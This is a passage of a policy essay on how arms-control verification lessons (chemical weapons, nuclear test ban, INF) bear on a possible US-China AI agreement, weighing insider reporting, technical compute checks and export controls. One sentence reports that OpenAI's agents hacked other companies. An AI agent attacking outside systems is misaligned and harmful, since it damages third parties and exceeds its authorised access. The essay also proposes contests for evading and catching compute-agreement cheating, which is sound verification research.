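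The Clinton administration and Senate Republicans agreed on 28 conditions, some of which addressed these fears. If an American company refused a challenge inspection, the government would have to obtain a criminal search warrant before inspectors could enter. No chemical sample could leave the country for analysis. In 1998 Congress also let the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These rules protected trade secrets, but they weakened the treaty as a check on the United States, and any other member could cite them to justify similar rules. An open state can therefore reduce its exposure to inspectors, but it then sees less of its rivals.

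Five further conditions remained in dispute. One would have kept the United States out until Russia joined, and another until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had all joined. A third would have barred inspectors from certain countries for fear of espionage. The Senate removed all five and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect. If the United States had not joined by then, it would have lost its seat on the executive council for at least a year.

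### The chemist both sides quoted

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had held a senior post at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, gave senators the best inside evidence about Russian cheating. In September 1992 he revealed in the newspaper Moscow News that the institute had secretly developed a new type of nerve agent, called novichok. Less than two weeks earlier, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text of the chemical weapons ban.

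The Russian security service arrested Mirzayanov in October and released him after 11 days. He lost his job, and his family lived on small grants from human rights groups. In March 1993 the prime minister added chemical weapons to the list of state secrets and made the change retroactive. Mirzayanov went to jail again in January 1994 for refusing to take part in his closed trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges that March, largely because of Western pressure, according to a David Wise article that Moynihan placed in the Senate's records (*Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, 1994).

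Even this disclosure was hard to confirm. A journalist who interviewed the Russian sources in 1992 recalls in NDTV's *What a Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok* that Western experts were extremely sceptical at first. The journalist could name the agent only after another month of interviews with scientists from the institute.

Critics of the chemical treaty welcomed Mirzayanov because his story suggested that Russia would cheat. He had at first advised against ratification, but by 1997 he had studied the treaty and changed his mind. In a letter to Senator Richard Lugar, published by the Federation of American Scientists, he called it the most workable way to bring the novichok programme under control. He had not realised how tough its inspections were, or that members could add new chemicals to its lists. He also predicted that if the Senate approved the treaty, Moscow would have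 little choice but to follow.

Russia did ratify the treaty that November, but inspections did not end the danger from novichok. In 2018 attackers used an agent of this type in Salisbury, England, and the British government blamed Russian military intelligence. Only then did the treaty's members add novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals, as McLeish describes in *Use of novichok agents*. By that time Mirzayanov's warning had been public for more than 25 years. He is a rare example of an insider in a formerly closed state who spoke publicly, survived and influenced an American debate, but he did so in the open years after the Soviet collapse and still suffered heavily for it.

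### The test ban in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty banned all nuclear explosions, including those underground, which Kennedy and Khrushchev had tried and failed to do. It also created a worldwide network of sensors. Members could request short-notice inspections, but at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council had to agree. Seismology had improved greatly since 1963. Burr and Montford write that by 2003 monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton, less than a tenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

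Opponents concentrated on smaller tests. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, argued that other countries could test at low yields or muffle their explosions while the United States kept strictly to zero yield. Muffling means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. Daley explains that the technique was real but that its value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents assumed that these conditions would favour the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the technique and the severe consequences of discovery.

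Supporters had a good argument that the treaty met the standard of effective verification, since a very small test might teach Russia little of military importance. But this treaty would also have affected the American arsenal. The United States had not tested since 1992 and relied on computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections of old warheads to keep its weapons reliable. Opponents doubted that these methods would always be enough, so they could argue that a rival might gain a little from cheating while the United States lost something by complying. President Bill Clinton offered safeguards, including a promise to consider withdrawing if the weapons laboratories could no longer certify an essential warhead.

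By early October Clinton knew he lacked the votes for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Some opponents, including the Virginia Republican John Warner, tried to delay the vote because they worried about how other countries would interpret an outright rejection. International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) describes how the effort collapsed on the last day. The Senate then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

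Ten years later, the two sides still disagreed about why the Senate rejected the treaty. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, blames miscalculation by the treaty's supporters, partisan divisions and many senators' failure to study the issues. Kyl (1999), in *The Real Story*, mocks the search for hidden motives and insists that senators rejected the treaty because it was bad.

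### Why two treaties passed

| | Missiles, 1988 | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Nuclear tests, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | 93–5 | 74–26 | 48–51 |
| President | Republican | Democrat | Democrat |
| Senate majority | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| American sacrifice | 856 warheads, against 3,154 Soviet ones | Weapons already due for destruction | The option to resume testing |
| Pressure of time | Moscow summit two days later | Treaty in force five days later | Vote arranged less than two weeks before |

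Doubts about verification alone cannot explain these results. In 1997 the Senate approved the chemical treaty although the CIA could not promise to detect small violations, and in 1999 it rejected a test ban that was probably easier to monitor. Party control cannot explain them either, because Republicans held the majority and Clinton was President in both years. The number of Republicans voting in favour fell from 29 to four between the two votes.

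Party politics must have contributed to that fall. Relations between Clinton and Republican senators were far worse after his impeachment trial in early 1999. Negotiators had worked on the chemical treaty under Reagan and completed it under George Bush, both Republicans, and Bush, Baker and the former Republican leader Bob Dole supported it. Clinton's own administration negotiated the test ban, and six former secretaries of defence opposed it. Senators had held 17 hearings on the chemical treaty over three and a half years, but hardly any on the test ban until the final week.

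Lugar's vote is the best evidence that substance mattered too. Helms and Kyl opposed both treaties, so their votes are little help in explaining how the treaties differed. Lugar, a Republican, had led the campaign for the chemical treaty and knew that Russia might cheat on it. In 1999 he opposed the test ban, citing weak verification and enforcement as well as doubts about keeping American warheads reliable. He apparently accepted an unequal risk of cheating when the United States gave up little, but not when it gave up something he thought it might need.

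The INF Treaty fits the same pattern. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than three times as many warheads as the United States, so it would have given up more even if it had hidden a few missiles. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist also helped, because few Republicans could plausibly accuse him of trusting the Soviets too much. The approaching Moscow summit gave wavering senators another reason to vote yes.

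The three votes suggest that complaints about unequal openness become much more powerful when a treaty restricts something the United States values and leads in, though three votes are too few to establish how much each factor counted. Strict limits on frontier AI would restrict something of that kind, so they would be more like the test ban than like the other two treaties.

### Agreements without a two-thirds vote

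A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement. Some of these agreements rest on the president's own authority, while others need ordinary legislation from both houses of Congress. Congress approved a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers by legislation in 1972. Since 1961, American law has required either a treaty or legislation for any agreement that limits the armed forces or their weapons in a militarily significant way. A president can also make a political commitment that is not legally binding, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

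These routes would not have saved the test ban, which failed to win even a simple majority, and the other two treaties won well over two-thirds. The two-thirds rule could change the outcome of a closer vote. A treaty needs 67 votes when every senator is present, while legislation normally needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate but must also pass the House. An AI agreement would probably need legislation anyway, because the President has limited power to stop private companies from training models on their own computers.

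An agreement that rests on one president's authority is also easier for the next president to abandon. Donald Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 without asking Congress. A formal treaty protects only partly against this, since Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty without a Senate vote. But a law implementing an AI agreement would remain in force until Congress repealed it. That would give China more reason to trust the agreement, but it would also bind the United States through its own courts.

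## The argument in Washington's debate over an AI agreement with China

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg want to prevent an AI agreement that would bind the United States through its own courts. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In July 2026 they argued that the United States should refuse to negotiate limits on AI with China and instead deny China the means to build advanced systems.

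### The case for refusing to negotiate

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind in both leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They expect American companies to obey an agreement "more or less" because the law would make them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They see the same pattern in China's trade agreements, Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties. They add that a state that cheats on a ban keeps learning about the banned technology after the states that obey it have stopped.

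They don't expect inspectors to solve this. The same AI model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, without any change that an inspector could count. They also think that nobody can usefully inspect or cap computing time, model weights, engineering talent or electricity, and that companies' secrecy about their models makes the task harder. They conclude that meaningful verification against an adversary is "almost impossible".

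Dodge and Hochberg's alternative does not require China's agreement. The United States and its allies make most of the machines, chips and designs that advanced AI requires, and could withhold them from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The controls would also cover rented computing, software and the movement of skilled people. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these advantages have a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could make it ten. They also argue that American companies should develop AI as fast as they can.

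The argument about a model's many uses works well against a rule on what AI may be used for. It is weaker against a ceiling on training, because the computing in a declared training run can be measured whatever the model does later. There is also some tension in arguing that nobody can cap China's computing power by inspection while relying on customs officers to cap it. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that a poorly enforced export control still slows China down, whereas a poorly enforced treaty slows down only the United States. But they concede that enforcement is poor today, citing a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

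Their Versailles example does not support their argument. By their own account, the other parties knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so better informants or sensors would not have helped.

### Obeying the law and getting caught

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is about whether countries would obey an agreement, and it would hold even if no insider in either country ever spoke out. They never claim that American employees would report violations more often than Chinese ones. The narrower argument about insiders concerns whether violations would be discovered, and it is hard to reconcile with theirs. They write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during the Cold War. If that were true of AI, American insiders would have no violations to expose, though they could still make false allegations or disclose lawful secrets.

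To use invented numbers, suppose that American law keeps the chance of an American violation down to 5%, while China has a 50% chance of cheating. If insiders would expose 95% of American violations and 3% of Chinese ones, the chance that the United States cheats and gets caught is about 5%, and the chance that China cheats and gets away with it is about 49%. For anyone who accepts the legal argument, undetected Chinese cheating is therefore a far larger problem than American leaks, which are minor.

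The two arguments also lead to different policies. Someone who worries only about insiders should be willing to sign once devices can detect Chinese violations well enough, but someone persuaded by Dodge and Hochberg might still refuse, because no device would make Chinese leaders answer to a judge. Good detection would help with Dodge and Hochberg's worry too, but only if Washington acted on the results.

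It is unclear how many American officials hold the narrower view. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, supports talks but says they must not drift toward "global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stresses keeping the American lead. Neither position depends on who would leak, perhaps because there is no draft treaty with an interview clause to attack.

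### What supporters of an agreement want the government to build

In a July 2026 open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for less than many headlines suggested, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, mentions neither China nor any method of verification.

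Some signatories were more specific. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted stronger transparency at home first, and then the capacity for international coordination that each side could verify. By a rough count, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed when the letter had 1,224 signatures. Those figures are weak evidence of what other staff thought, because people chose whether to sign and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

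Evidence on what the wider public thinks is even less direct. A Gallup poll cited by the Institute for Progress (IFP) found that a large majority of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, but people can hold that position without having any view on whether China would keep a treaty.

IFP turned the letter's general request into 23 recommendations, six of them on verification. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would provide hardware on which engineers could build and break prototypes; an ideal cluster would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. It would also coordinate a pilot data centre where intelligence agencies would try to defeat the verification measures. Two federal research agencies would fund further work. IFP notes that, by some optimistic measures,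 barely 50 people in the world now work on technical AI verification.

The most useful proposal is probably a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements and catch others cheating. Each team would receive a small computing cluster and sign agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Organisers would pay teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and teams that could prove another had broken one. This would produce evidence that both sides of the Washington debate lack about how often a determined cheater can avoid detection by the equipment.

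Until such equipment works, IFP expects any international agreement to need blunt methods such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. "Pacing" could then become a euphemism for stopping. If governments sign early, IFP expects that intelligence agencies will have to do much of the checking on whether the other side is complying.

Its plan for insiders is therefore deliberately one-sided. American employees would get better legal protection, under bills that send their reports to American authorities. American agencies would use human sources and intercepted communications to collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and leading researchers. They would also help American companies divide up sensitive information and mislead foreign spies. These measures would narrow the detection gap by improving American detection and weakening Chinese detection, but they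 would also remove some of the reassurance that China gets from American openness.

IFP agrees with Dodge and Hochberg about export controls. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and a lead of about eight months in model capabilities, and that stronger policies might in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. But Dodge and Hochberg want to use the lead to keep racing, while IFP wants to use it to gain time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

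IFP's argument is stronger, because denial only delays China. IFP reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of America's computing power could match today's American models in about two years, and theft of model weights could make the delay much shorter. The estimates of five to ten years that Dodge and Hochberg cite also imply that the United States will eventually be unable to hold China back.

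### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI but have made hardly any progress on rules. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought such talks would serve Washington even without a deal, because they expected to gain insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The talks give an open state a modest way to learn about a closed one, since the Chinese experts who take part have permission to speak.

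Relations were poor when the leaders prepared to meet again. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent nevertheless met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

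Senator Bernie Sanders called for a comprehensive AI treaty and cited Reagan and Gorbachev as a precedent, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Seventeen senators then asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on testing, oversight and human control. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that all seventeen were Democrats and that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

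The White House announced two results of Xi's state visit in late September: a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The White House fact sheet did not define "incident".

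An incident channel could be worth more to Washington than to Beijing. When OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July, Chinese officials could read about it in the news. A similar accident in a Chinese laboratory might never become public, so a Chinese call on the channel could tell Washington something new. But Beijing might not make the call. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Washington also cannot report American accidents unless it learns of them. IFP notes that neither California's AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

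Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the pledge more narrowly, as covering "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target in a small strike might violate the broader version but not the narrower one. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

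Neither government has published terms for verifying any of these commitments. The military pledge needs them, unlike the dialogue, but it would be extremely hard to check because a satellite or a power meter cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. The soldiers and officials who would know are sworn to secrecy. In the earlier illustration for classified work, insiders exposed an American violation 10% of the time and a Chinese one 3% of the time. At those rates the pledge would be unequal, but the bigger problem is that neither country could rely on catching the other.

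Washington has pursued talks with China while also trying to deny it advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How three packages might fare

Nobody has put a verification package before Congress, so this comparison of three designs' prospects is analysis, not reported fact. The first design would rely only on insiders, through whistleblower channels, interviews and asylum, and the second only on technical checks. The third would combine both and add safeguards for American secrets.

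The figures in the table are illustrative. As in the earlier whistleblower example, each side has 300 insiders, and the programme raises the Chinese reporting rate to 0.1% a year but leaves the American rate at 1%. Technical checks catch 90% of American violations and 50% of Chinese ones. The safeguards let each country withhold some information, which lowers those detection rates to 80% and 40%.

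| Package | American violation found | Chinese violation found | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 95% | 26% | 69 points |
| Technical checks only | 99.5% | 51.5% | 48 points |
| Both, with safeguards | 99% | 56% | 43 points |

The row for technical checks still includes ordinary leaks, because an American engineer could still call a reporter if a treaty left out whistleblowers. Leaving them out would therefore not remove the United States' exposure.

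A package that relied only on insiders would probably fail quickly. The FBI would object to regular private meetings between Chinese officials and American engineers, especially while the government is accusing Chinese companies of stealing from American laboratories. Companies would fear for their trade secrets. Senators would ask why they should accept rules when three out of four Chinese violations would go unnoticed for a year. Even the Democrats who want an agreement asked for verification by technology. The package's one attraction is that governments could set it up soon.

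Companies might be the easiest to persuade to accept an agreement that relies only on technical checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July letter, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on tools for pacing AI. Companies would still resist equipment that slowed their data centres or revealed customers' data. Their support would also depend on whether the agreement bound China in practice. Even in his September call for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous.

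Security agencies would find it harder to accept foreign sensors near computers that also do classified work. They could also tell senators, correctly, that taps in declared data centres would not find a secret data centre. Senators who share Kratsios's dislike of global governance might prefer a bilateral deal, with American inspectors in China, to an international authority. But they would first want to see the equipment survive a serious attack, which it has not yet done.

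The hardware firm Amodo, which has an interest because it develops verification equipment, describes an arrangement in which the United States and China would agree on a narrow list of claims to check. They would withhold model weights, training data, customer data and details of unrelated infrastructure. Intelligence, whistleblowers and audits would supplement the verification devices. IFP mentions a further safeguard, an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would examine secret files, report only whether a violation had occurred, and then have its memory wiped.

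Companies would like these protections, and security agencies would object less to them than to open-ended interviews. But China could claim every protection too, which would reduce the share of Chinese violations caught by the combined package in the table from 63% to 56%.

A safeguard that makes the whistleblower clauses acceptable in Washington could make them useless in China. The obvious way to protect American secrets is to have American employees report to an American office, which would pass on only the fact of a suspected violation. If China adopted the same rule, a Chinese engineer would have to report to the government that might have ordered the violation. The programme would then probably do nothing to raise the Chinese reporting rate, and the chance of finding a Chinese violation would fall to 42%.

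The agreement most likely to win support in Washington would therefore probably include technical checks and leave out most insider reporting. The United States would protect whistleblowers under its own law and look for Chinese sources through its intelligence agencies, much as IFP recommends. China would look for American sources through its own agencies and would also draw on reporting in American newspapers. This approach would give up on legal protection for Chinese informants, which was unlikely anyway.

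Such an agreement would still face a difficult vote. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator attends, and seventeen senators are about a quarter of that. Most of the others would want to know why the leading country should accept limits at all. Better monitoring would not persuade them unless they also believed that unrestricted AI is dangerous to Americans even when the United States is ahead.

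Congress could address Dodge and Hochberg's legal objection by making the law that put the agreement into effect expire every year unless the President certified that American agencies had adequate access in China and had found no serious violation. If China obstructed the checks, American companies would then be free of the limits even if leaders lacked the political will to act, as they did after Versailles. But China would trust such a law less than a permanent one, and a president who disliked the agreement could refuse to certify. The certificate would also provide almost no assurance if American agencies could detect only 3% of Chinese violations, because they would normally find nothing whether or not China was cheating.
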